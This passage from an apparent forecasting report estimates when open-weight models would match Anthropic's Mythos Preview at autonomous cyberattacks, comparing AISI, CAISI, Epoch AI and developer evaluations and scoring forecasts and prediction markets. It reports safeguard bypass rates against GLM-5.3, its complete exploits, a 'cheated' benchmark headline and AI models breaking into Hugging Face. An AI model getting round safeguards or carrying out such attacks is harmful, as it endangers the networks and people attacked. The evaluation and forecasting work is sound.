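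Converting points to months introduces error because the result depends on how fast the frontier was rising at the time. An error of 100 points in the open model's score shifts the estimated lag by one month if the frontier was rising by 100 points a month, but by four months if it was rising by 25. For example, on Epoch AI's separate scale of general capability, the best open-weight models were on average 8 points, or four months, behind the frontier from January to May 2026. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about 8 points apart on that scale, but OpenAI released them about eight months apart.

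Other estimates fall within the same broad range. A study of 291 attack tasks found that Z.ai's earlier model, GLM-5, was 5.7 months behind the leading closed models. Ten security professionals helped establish how long the tasks take humans. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the study in his newsletter, and 4o4 AI also reported on it.

AISI's figures suggest that the cyber lag shrank between 2025 and 2026, but the later figures are based on two open-weight models. The general lag shows no such trend. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The lag also differs between skills, and was about seven months on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly.

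### From GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the next strong open-weight candidate, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested it together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the frontier.

One of the tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web code. A model earns credit for each stage of an exploit it reaches, and the last stage is running the attacker's own program. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. However, Kimi K3 did not reach the last stage for any flaw, while the most capable models reached it for 20 on average. When Anthropic described ExploitBench results in May, Mythos Preview had reached the last stage for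 21 flaws. Only one other model on the scoreboard had reached it, for two flaws and only with specially built software around it.

Kimi K3 came closer to the frontier on The Last Ones. It averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed all 32 in one of ten attempts. AISI and CAISI concluded from this single success that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks. AISI had reached the same conclusion about Mythos Preview in April.

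If the milestone is an open-weight model that can finish this range at all, Kimi K3 reached it less than four months after Mythos Preview, assuming Moonshot kept to its timetable. If the model has to finish as often as Mythos Preview, which did so in 6 of 10 runs, Kimi K3 fell well short with 1 in 10. That one success could also be due to luck, since a model with a true success rate of 5% would finish at least once in ten attempts about 40% of the time.

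### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and planned to withhold the weights for two weeks, until around 28 August. It published them before the end of the month, under a licence that permits almost any use.

CNA reports that Z.ai built the model on the same base as GLM-5.2, which was only two months old, and trained it further in longer and more varied task environments. A forecaster watching for the next large base model would therefore have missed the year's most important open-weight release for cyber skills.

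By Z.ai's own figures, which nobody had independently verified at the time, GLM-5.3 was near the frontier at finding flaws but further behind at exploiting them. On CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Z.ai also gave both models a set of attack-development tasks with a time limit. GLM-5.3 completed 105 in two hours and 130 in six hours, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. The gap widened with more time, as the extra four hours raised GLM-5.3's total by about 24% and Mythos 5's by about 36%.

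Anthropic's test is the more direct one for dating the spread of that capability because it compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, the model from April. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12%), and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (14%). The difference of 1.5 percentage points is too small to distinguish the two models on this test, since its standard error would be about 2.3 points even if every attempt were independent. The real uncertainty is larger because the attempts were repeated on the same 41 flaws.

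In a second Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while neither GLM-5.2 nor Opus 4.6 did so in any. Four successes are few, but they suggest that GLM-5.3 had surpassed February's best models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting such models, so its results need outside confirmation.

CAISI partly confirmed this picture on 17 September, calling GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far but placing it about four months behind the leading American systems. Irregular's results are less favourable to GLM-5.3. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* reports that the model completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, which were based on real incidents, at least once. That was Irregular's best result for any open-weight model. The Straits Times'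 *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* adds that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment whose tests were not identical.

Irregular saw a progression in GLM-5.3 that it had first observed in closed models with GPT-5.2, in December 2025. If GLM-5.3 is near the start of that progression, it trails closed models by about eight months on whole attacks. Irregular also tested how well the model finds flaws planted in open-source code. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, GLM-5.3 had used code memorized from training, so high scores for finding flaws in public code may overstate what a model can do with code it has never seen. Irregular has seen closed models use memorized code too, so memorization doesn't explain the gap between them and GLM-5.3.

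The date of broad availability also depends on whether the safeguards work. Z.ai said it had added filters, monitoring and training to refuse malicious tasks, and that it would reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past these safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attempts failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks. The late August release therefore counts as broad availability despite the safeguards, provided the model is capable enough.

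GLM-5.3 still ranked first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's cyber index on 16 October, so no later open-weight model had settled that question by clearly passing Mythos Preview.

### Dating the match with Mythos Preview

With the lags that AISI had published by July, a forecaster could work out when an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview:

7 April 2026 + 4 to 7 months = 7 August to 7 November 2026

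7 April 2026 + 6 to 10 months = 7 October 2026 to 7 February 2027

GLM-5.3's weights were released in late August, 4.7 months after Mythos Preview was announced. If GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, it did so early in the window based on the July 2026 lags and more than five weeks before the window based on the 2025 lags began.

Estimates of GLM-5.3's lag differ on whether it matched Mythos Preview. CAISI estimated a lag of about four months. Counting back from late August gives late April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were the leading closed models. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 scored at the level the closed frontier had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. From the same starting date, that gives late January or February, the time of Opus 4.6 and at least five weeks before Mythos Preview.

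| Tester | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, combined tests | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

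Part of the conflict may come from how testers handle a jump in closed models' scores, which can lead them to report different lags for the same performance. Suppose an open model scores just below Mythos Preview, and the next-best closed model dates from early February. A tester who compares the open model only with the last closed model it has equalled would count from February and report a lag of more than six months. A tester who draws a smooth line through the closed models' scores would match the open model's score to a date between February and April, perhaps close to April, and report a lag of about five months.

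The estimated delay probably also depends on the choice of tests. GLM-5.3 equalled Mythos Preview at building complete exploits for one piece of software, but Z.ai had reported results on that benchmark before and may have had it in mind during training. On Irregular's scenarios, which are closer to a whole attack, GLM-5.3 was further behind Mythos Preview, as GLM-5.2 had been on AISI's cyber ranges. The evidence for a match in August is therefore fairly good for exploit-building and weak for whole attacks. If GLM-5.3 did not match Mythos Preview at whole attacks, the delay for that ability had not ended by the autumn and was already longer than four months, AISI's lowest estimate.

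Developers' own claims are not enough to establish when others have this capability. In June the Chinese security company 360 said that its Tulongfeng system, which combines AI models with security data and automated tools, was equivalent to Mythos, but according to CNA nobody had independently verified this. The American security firm Aisle made a similar claim that month about its own AI agents, which Axios reported had outperformed Mythos in several tests. Both are systems built around models, and they could give an attacker or a defender much of the capability before any open-weight model has it. Measuring the lag between models alone would miss this.

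### Past lags after a jump at the frontier

AISI estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, but warned that this figure did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. All the closed models it had matched to open ones dated from February 2026 or earlier. Epoch AI similarly wrote in July that the break in the trend made it hard to know how long open-weight models would need to catch up.

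The reason is that a measured lag looks backwards. It gives the age of the closed model that today's best open one has equalled, while a forecaster wants to know how long it will take to equal today's best closed model. The two are the same length only if both groups improve at a steady and equal rate. In the previous section, Epoch AI's trend line would have reached Mythos Preview's score about seven months after the model appeared. If open-weight developers had been following that line 4 to 7 months behind, and had stayed on it, they would have needed both delays:

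7 months + 4 to 7 months = 11 to 14 months

That gives an estimate of March to June 2027. Epoch AI's interval of 3 to 13 months for the jump widens the estimate to between November 2026 and December 2027. In April 2026, a forecaster could defend any of these dates, depending on whether they expected open-weight models to make a similar jump or keep improving at the old rate.

The ExploitBench results suggest a jump in the capability of open-weight models. In the joint British and American tests, the best open-weight score rose from 24% for June's model to 32% for July's, and Z.ai reported 54.4% in August. Z.ai ran its own test, so its figure is not strictly comparable with the others, but GLM-5.3's complete exploits in Anthropic's test also suggest a jump.

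Open-weight developers had some advantages. After April they knew the capability was possible, and Z.ai showed that further training of an existing base model could produce much of it within two months. There were also reasons to expect a longer delay. Pukar Hamal, who runs the American company SecurityPal AI, told Axios in June that China lacked both the advanced chips and the vast amounts of data needed for a competitive frontier model. Restricted access may also slow imitation, because developers can't train on the answers of a model they can't use.

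*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of a test called WeirdML, shows another problem with past lags. It measures the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass each of several score thresholds, though its conclusions rest on very little data. This lag can be measured only for thresholds that an open model has already passed. Suppose closed models passed five thresholds, and open models passed three of them after 4, 5 and 6 months but have still not passed the other two after 8. The average of the completed lags is 5 months, but the average over all five thresholds is already at least 6.2 months and still growing. Forecasters who average only completed lags will therefore expect open models to catch up too soon. The error is worst just after closed models jump ahead, when open models have yet to pass several thresholds.

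Release dates also don't show how long developers have had their models. Epoch AI's July article was about an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and one of those models was unreleased and more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The lag behind closed developers' internal models is therefore longer than the lag behind their released ones. This doesn't change the forecast for Mythos Preview's level, as long as the forecaster counts from the April announcement, but someone forecasting the spread of the next capability may be able to start counting before the public has heard of it.

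### When an attacker can use the model

A lag between release dates is not the time an attacker has to wait. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* separates the release of the weights from effective use, which also requires suitable hardware, software and skill:

date of effective use = the earlier of [date the attacker finds another substitute] and [release of the weights + time to put them to use]

Others can gain access before or after the release date. A well-funded group can steal a model or buy access through an intermediary without waiting for the weights. In the paper's baseline, sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a restricted model, and ordinary defenders need about 1.43 years. These figures are assumptions for comparing policies, not measurements, and the release of GLM-5.3 within five months would have provided a substitute sooner than either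 figure.

People who depend on the weights first need hardware that can run them. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer. Users can rent machines, but Lawfare tells governments to prepare for a world in which everyone runs such a model on their own desk, and that comes later than the release of the weights. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year or less. That finding concerned AI performance in general. If it also holds for cyber skills, home computers could run models at Mythos Preview's level by about April 2027.

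Cost is a smaller obstacle. AISI estimates that a full 100-million-token run on one of its ranges costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Anthropic's researchers got a working exploit for known flaws from GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, for $20.40. The model ran for eight hours, but the researchers spent only 20 minutes on the work. They are experts, though, and a less skilled user might take much longer to choose a target or notice that the model had gone wrong.

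Attackers may still get through these steps faster than the people they attack. Papadatos, a critic of open release, told The Next Web that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. A skilled team took at most two months to put GLM-5.3 to use. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that the model had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases.

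## The dates that were forecast and how they were judged

Most public forecasts of broad availability were made in the eleven weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and most of their dates fall between October 2026 and mid-2027. The forecasters had different events in mind. Some meant a public release by Anthropic itself, some meant an open-weight model of equal skill, and one meant the day when attackers with no skill would have such tools. The same releases therefore make some forecasts look early and others correct, and leave several undecided.

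### A forecast from 2025

Dean's (2025) *Security Forecast* came out a year before Mythos Preview, as part of AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress. It projected how well the best internal models of the leading American and Chinese AI companies would hack. Its unit, the "hacking horizon", is a 50% time horizon measured in the working time of a top team of five.

| Date | Leading American company | Leading Chinese company |
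|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 50 minutes | 12 minutes |
| December 2026 | 5 hours | 2 hours |
| April 2027 | 24 hours | 10 hours |
| August 2027 | 400 hours | 100 hours |

To get a date from these figures, a reader has to choose a threshold. AISI's range The Last Ones would take one expert about 20 hours, or a team of five about 4 hours if the work divided perfectly, and Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 runs. If the threshold is 4 hours and growth between Dean's figures is steadily exponential, the American company reaches it around the start of November 2026 and the Chinese company in early February 2027. Mythos Preview was almost seven months ahead of the American date. If GLM-5.3 matching Mythos Preview at exploit-building counts as the Chinese company reaching the threshold, the gap between the two was 4.7 months, while Dean's figures imply about three. On that basis, the Chinese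 company was only about five months early, because the capability took longer to spread than Dean's figures imply.

This comparison is rough because one undefended range can't represent half of all hacking tasks, and because Dean was forecasting what companies would have internally, whether or not they published it. His figures for the public benchmark Cybench are easier to check. He expected the leading company to score 80% in December 2025, and Irregular had recorded 82% that November. He expected 100% in December 2026, but Mythos Preview reached it that April, according to Citizen Hacker's *How long until Mythos-level capability is generally available*, an anonymous site that tracks open-weight models.

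Dean also used surveys, which give a date less directly. In a January 2025 workshop poll, ten participants estimated the length of the hacking tasks an AI would have to manage before it could take over the servers it runs on. The poll's figure was 271 days. Dean rounded this to about a year and took the date from his own projection, in which the leading American company reaches that level around October 2027. Any error in the projection therefore affects the date.

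In an earlier poll, 21 of 27 people (78%) agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model's weights from an American company before 2030. That percentage is not an estimate of the chance of theft, because someone who put the chance at 55% would have agreed, as would someone who put it at 95%.

### Verbal ranges

On 7 April Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said that defenders had "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up "in bug finding", according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Six months from that day is 7 October. More than five weeks before that date, GLM-5.3 was level with Anthropic's best model at finding known flaws, by Z.ai's figures. Judged by his own wording, Stamos's forecast was therefore slightly late.

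CFR's *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point*, also from April, mentions a report that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic in building a model with comparable attack skills. That would again put the date in October. But GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released that same month in April, nearly matched Mythos on The Last Ones.

Anthropic's first statements were vaguer and gave no date that could turn out wrong. On 29 March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted an unpublished post in which Anthropic said that Mythos "presages an upcoming wave" of models able to exploit vulnerabilities. At the launch in April, Anthropic said it expected frontier capabilities to advance substantially "over just the next few months" and that it would "not be long" before others had them.

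Longer ranges followed. In *Anthropic Mythos*, an essay of 28 April, Blank (2026) predicted that "script kiddies", unskilled attackers who run other people's software, would have such tools "within a few months (and certainly within a year)". The next two forecasts come from second-hand summaries, so the wording may not be the speakers' own. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI, thought in April that Chinese models, possibly with open weights, could reach parity within nine months, according to Blockchain News' *Mythos Cyber Capabilities*. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave China 12 months, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

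On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues wrote that they expected such models to be widely available in 6 to 12 months. On 2 June, Anthropic gave the same range for a different event, writing in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected "many other AI companies" to have Mythos-class models "within 6 to 12 months". It warned that these companies could release the models without safeguards against misuse.

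Cheng and colleagues' version requires only one company to publish its model's weights, while the June version requires "many" companies to have such models, whether or not they publish the weights. By the autumn, OpenAI clearly had one and Z.ai arguably did, but most people wouldn't call two companies "many".

The phrase "within 6 to 12 months" is also ambiguous. If it means a window, the window runs from 2 December 2026 to 2 June 2027, and an arrival in August 2026 is early. If it means a deadline and Anthropic was unsure of the exact date, an arrival in August meets it. Anthropic probably meant a window, since a pure deadline would not need the lower number.

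Ranges like this also shift later when people repeat them. Six months runs to 7 October if counted from Stamos's interview and to 2 December if counted from Anthropic's June post. SC Media repeated Anthropic's range of 6 to 12 months in July without saying when it began, so a reader counting from July would have put the earliest date in January 2027. *Anthropic Mythos, AI, and Cybersecurity*, by the security company Flare, gives a wider range, calling it likely that an open-weight model with Mythos-level capabilities will be available within 6 to 18 months. The article refers to the takeover of a poorly defended network, which AISI reported on 13 April, so it was written no earlier than that date and its window can't open before mid-October 2026.

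Developers' statements about their own releases were more accurate, but the developers controlled the outcome. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that Anthropic said on 28 May it would release models with Mythos-level cyber skills to all customers "in the coming weeks". Anthropic released Fable 5 twelve days later. Even this announcement was hard to interpret in the meantime. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built, but a week later it decided that its safeguards were good enough.

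### "Not years, it is months"

On 22 June the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). It predicts that frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. People quoted its statement about timing, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

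The statement does not say what will happen at the end of those months, and it names no model, test or level of public access. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took it to mean that models with advanced hacking skills were "months away" from public availability and would be broadly available "within the year". The article puts "months away" in quotation marks, but the phrase does not appear in the agencies' statement. The Australian Signals Directorate, one of the signatories, gave a more modest summary in its *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), saying that an organisation's assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated in months. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concluded that the agencies thought the capability could no longer be contained, and agreed with them because open-weight models had already closed the gap.

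So one sentence was interpreted in three ways: as a forecast of public access, as a remark about planning, and as a description of something that had already happened. CyberScoop's version was also odd because one of its examples was Fable 5, which the public had been able to use for three days before its suspension on 12 June and could use again from 1 July.

Even if everyone agreed on which event was being forecast, "months" would rule out few dates. If it means at least two months, and "not years" means less than two years, the window runs from 22 August 2026 to 22 June 2028. GLM-5.3's weights came out just after the window opened, but an open-weight model released 20 months later would fit equally well. The agencies also gave no probability. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the US House Homeland Security Committee, made scoring even harder by telling CyberScoop that China was "just months,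 if not now weeks, away" from comparable capabilities.

A version of the forecast that could be scored might give a 70% chance that an open-weight model will finish The Last Ones in at least 5 of 10 runs by 31 December 2026. The agencies had little need for this precision because they wanted executives to patch faster, replace old systems and rehearse for incidents, which is sound advice whether the date is three or fifteen months away.

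### A fitted trend and a play-money market

In late April 2026 the anonymous author of the site Citizen Hacker put the chance of "full parity" between a downloadable model and Mythos Preview before the end of the year at 85%. Full parity requires a match on three benchmarks, one each for scientific reasoning, software engineering and cyber skills. For each benchmark, the author fits a growth curve to the best scores of unrestricted models and extends it until it reaches Mythos Preview's score. Repeating the fit on 1,000 random resamples of the data gives 1,000 possible dates, and the share that fall before 31 December is the probability for that benchmark. The author multiplies the three probabilities to get the total. If the three were equal, each would be about 95%.

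Multiplying assumes that the three benchmarks are independent. They probably aren't, because a better base model tends to improve results on all of them. If so, the true combined chance is higher than the product. The resampling errs in the opposite direction because it measures the curve's uncertainty only if the trend continues, so 85% is probably overconfident in that respect. The site also gives a range of past delays. Open models once took about 440 days to catch up on a software benchmark, and later took about 106. Counted from 7 April 2026, those delays give dates of 21 June 2027 and 22 July 2026.

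A different kind of probability comes from prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price reflects how likely they think it is. Manifold's *Stephen Casper* is a play-money market on whether "a system with comparable cyber capabilities to Mythos will be widely available" by the end of 2026. The title attributes this prediction to Casper, an AI safety researcher. In mid-June the market stood at 90%.

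An AI system wrote the resolution criteria for that market, and they are ambiguous. They compare models with what Mythos could do in April 2026, based on expert opinion, benchmarks or "industry consensus". If there is no consensus, the market resolves on the balance of evidence. "Widely available" includes access for "enterprise customers via API", meaning companies that connect their own software to the model. Read literally, that could include the vetted companies that already had access to restricted models. It is also unclear whether a model counts if filters block most of its attack skills. The 90% therefore reflects both the chance of the event and the chance that whoever settles the market interprets the criteria generously.

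### The Kalshi ladder

Kalshi is an American exchange where people trade contracts on future events for real money. Each contract pays a dollar if the event happens before a given date, so a price of 62 cents implies a chance of about 62%. Contracts on the same event with successive dates form a ladder, and the difference between two neighboring prices gives the implied probability that the event happens between those dates.

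In late April 2026, Kalshi's contracts on a public release of Mythos stood at about 62% for a release before 1 September and 91% for one before 1 January 2027. Read as probabilities, these prices put the median date before 1 September. They leave 29% for the last four months of the year and 9% for a later release or none. A trader could also work out what the ladder implied for someone who reached 1 September without a release:

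P(release by 1 January, given none by 1 September) = (0.91 − 0.62) ÷ 0.38 ≈ 0.76

There was almost no trading at the time, so these prices are weak evidence of what anyone believed. The last price in such a market may be days old, and one person can move it with a few dollars.

Hari (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds*, reports that the contract for 1 September settled as No, which met the condition in the formula. That evening, traders were bidding 15 cents for the 1 January contract and asking 24. The April prices had implied that, in this situation, the January contract would have a 76% chance of settling as Yes.

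By then far more people were trading, and the midpoints between buying and selling offers give a probability for every date on the ladder. The probability of a release is 3.5% before 1 October, 10.5% before 1 November, 16% before 1 December and 19.5% before 1 January. October is the most likely month, with 7 percentage points, but about 80% of the probability lies after the last date or on no release. Because the last price is below 50%, the ladder has no median date, and reporting "October" as the market's forecast would be misleading.

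Even in September, a single price could be misleading. The last trade on the January contract was at 25 cents, but it was for only 38 contracts, worth less than $10 in total. In the hour after Anthropic announced new models that day, the price had ranged from 13 to 39 cents. Prices can also stay too high because betting against them ties up money. According to Hari, someone betting against a release would have had to put up 86 cents for four months to earn 14, so a trader who thought 15% was slightly too high might not have bothered to correct it.

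### One release under several rules

The fall from 76% to about 20% doesn't mean traders had become pessimistic about Anthropic selling powerful models. On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5.1 has safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. The releases could affect two sets of Kalshi contracts, and Hari quotes the rules of both.

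The first set of contracts, the ladder above, requires "a model called Mythos" to be released to the public outside a closed beta, though access may require an expensive subscription. These contracts stayed open because Fable 5.1 did not have the Mythos name and Mythos 5.1 was not released to the public. The second set was about Anthropic's next model in the "Mythos tier", which the rules define to include models with the Fable name, except Fable 5. Fable 5.1 met that rule, and Kalshi paid the holders of the October and November contracts the same afternoon.

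A third market's rule, which the market-data site Struct reproduces, accepts any model that has "Mythos" in its name or that Anthropic officially describes as "Mythos-class" or similar. An open waiting list counts as public access, but a closed beta does not. Fable 5 appears to meet those conditions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, describes it as the first model of the Mythos tier on general release. Depending on the rule, the date is 9 June, 1 September or still in the future.

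Hari splits the price of the January contract into two probabilities, which he estimates roughly. If there was an 85% chance of another Mythos-tier release by the end of the year, and a 25% chance that the public version would carry the Mythos name, the contract should cost about 21 cents. His 85% is not far from the 76% that the April ladder had implied, which suggests that the traders' main mistake was about the name.

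Anthropic said on 9 June that it had no clear timeline for extending Mythos 5 even to more vetted users (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). On 21 August it announced that the model was available inside its product Claude Security (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Kalshi still settled the 1 September contract as No, so access through Claude Security evidently did not count as a public release.

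### Results under three definitions

In the table below, every forecast is judged against the same three definitions of the milestone, however the forecast itself was worded. The first definition is public access, behind safeguards, to a model with this level of capability. This report counts that from Fable 5 on 9 June rather than from GPT-5.5 in April.

The second definition is an open-weight model matching Mythos Preview on one benchmark, and the choice of benchmark matters a great deal. SC Media describes a test by the security company Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's coding tool, 39% to 37%, at detecting one common type of access-control flaw. The scores are F1, which combines the share of real flaws a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. Semgrep titled its post "We have Mythos at home", but it had compared GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's public Opus models,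 in a single run on one dataset. Its co-founder Drew Dennison told SC Media that Mythos stood out for building exploits, and that "nothing open-weight is close to that". The table therefore uses complete exploits on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, and dates the match to late August, when GLM-5.3's weights were released.

The third definition is a match across many tests, such as the roughly fifteen benchmarks in Epoch AI's cyber index. No open-weight model had clearly achieved this by 16 October, so the column for this definition shows the status on that date.

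When a forecast gives a range of dates, an arrival before the start of the range counts as early. When it gives only a deadline, any arrival before that date counts as on time rather than early. A round figure such as "something like six months" has a margin of one month on either side.

| Forecast | Implied date | Public access behind safeguards | Open weights, one benchmark | Open weights, across tests |
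|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamos, 7 April: "something like six months" | 7 September to 7 November 2026 | Early | Early | Unresolved |
| Mollick, April: within nine months | By January 2027 | On time | On time | Unresolved |
| Amodei, April: within 12 months | By April 2027 | On time | On time | Unresolved |
| Blank, 28 April: "certainly within a year" | By 28 April 2027 | On time | On time | Unresolved |
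| Citizen Hacker, late April: 85% | By 31 December 2026 | On time | On time | Unresolved |
| Kalshi, late April: 62% | By 1 September 2026 | On time | Not forecast | Not forecast |
| Flare, mid-April or later: 6 to 18 months | From mid-October 2026 at the earliest | Early | Early | Unresolved |
| Cheng and colleagues, 22 May: 6 to 12 months | 22 November 2026 to 22 May 2027 | Early | Early | Unresolved |
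| Anthropic, 28 May: "in the coming weeks" | June or July 2026 | On time | Not forecast | Not forecast |
| Anthropic, 2 June: "within 6 to 12 months" | 2 December 2026 to 2 June 2027 | Early | Early | Unresolved |
| Casper's prediction on Manifold, mid-June: 90% | By 31 December 2026 | On time | On time | Unresolved |
| Five Eyes agencies, 22 June: "not years, it is months" | None | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |
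| CyberScoop's reading of the agencies: "within the year" | By 31 December 2026 | On time, with Fable 5's return on 1 July | On time | Unresolved |

Under the first two definitions, every forecast with a window was too late. On the single benchmark, the open-weight match came about three months before Cheng and colleagues' window opened and a little longer before Anthropic's did. Stamos missed by a week or two and would count as on time with a two-month tolerance. He gave a similar number of months but started counting earlier, so his better result is not evidence of better judgement.

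Many entries are marked "on time" because the deadlines were generous. A forecast that allows a year is right whether the event takes four months or eleven, so it is of little use to someone planning repairs. No forecast in the first two columns was late. In the third, the first deadlines are on 31 December 2026. If no open-weight model matches Mythos Preview across tests by then, Citizen Hacker's forecast and Casper's will be late under that definition.

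Forecasts that include a probability can be judged more finely, often with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Citizen Hacker's 85% forecast will score 0.02 if full parity arrives in time and 0.72 if it does not.

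Kalshi gave a 62% chance that the public would be able to use a model called Mythos by 1 September. That did not happen, so the forecast received a Brier score of 0.38, worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have received. If the contract had accepted the name Fable, the same forecast would have scored 0.14.

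## How often AI milestones arrive before their forecast dates

Most forecasters who gave a window for when AI models with autonomous cyber capability would become broadly available chose one that opened too late. If AI milestones usually come early, a forecaster could correct for this by making every forecast date earlier. Published records support this correction for benchmark scores, but not for laboratory work and other physical tasks. Even for benchmark scores, the support is weaker than the best-known cases suggest.

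Some questions in these records can be answered on a fixed date, such as "What will the best score be on 30 June 2022?" Others, such as "When will an AI win a gold medal?", can't be answered until the event happens. An evaluator who looks only at answered questions of the second type will therefore see mostly early arrivals.

### MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would achieve on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each question had a prize pool of $5,000. Two of the benchmarks, MATH (mathematics competition problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level), became standard examples in later debates.

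Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first forecasts with the results. The forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH, and the best system scored 50.3%. They predicted 57.1% on MMLU, and the result was 68%. Both results were in the far tail of the forecasters' distributions. They had not expected a score above 50% on MATH until 2025, so it came about three years early. Progress was somewhat faster than predicted on a video benchmark and somewhat slower on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether models recognise images altered to fool them.

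The forecasters were probably not unusually bad. Steinhardt himself had thought their MATH forecast was aggressive. He also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the MATH score in 2026. The score in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. However, Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, who had published his own forecasts for the contest, thought there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% range without that limit. He thought the MATH result would probably have fallen outside his range even without it.

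The MATH result also depended heavily on the exact closing date. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a model its developer announced on the day the question closed. The record until then was about 7%, so the 12.7% forecast would have been too high if the question had closed one day earlier.

A year later the results were closer to the forecasts. Steinhardt had registered predictions in July 2022. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the MATH result of June 2023, 69.6%, fell at his 41st percentile, slightly below his median, and the MMLU result at his 66th, slightly above it. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution. Before the results, Steinhardt had publicly criticised their MMLU median of 72.5% as too low, because combining two existing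 methods would already have given about 74%. Two results are a small sample, but they show that forecasters could predict these scores reasonably well.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people forecast, held a much larger exercise in 2022. It asked 169 people a total of 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change. Some participants were experts in these fields, and others were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* evaluates the 38 questions that had been answered by 2025. Four of the AI results surprised both groups:

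| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

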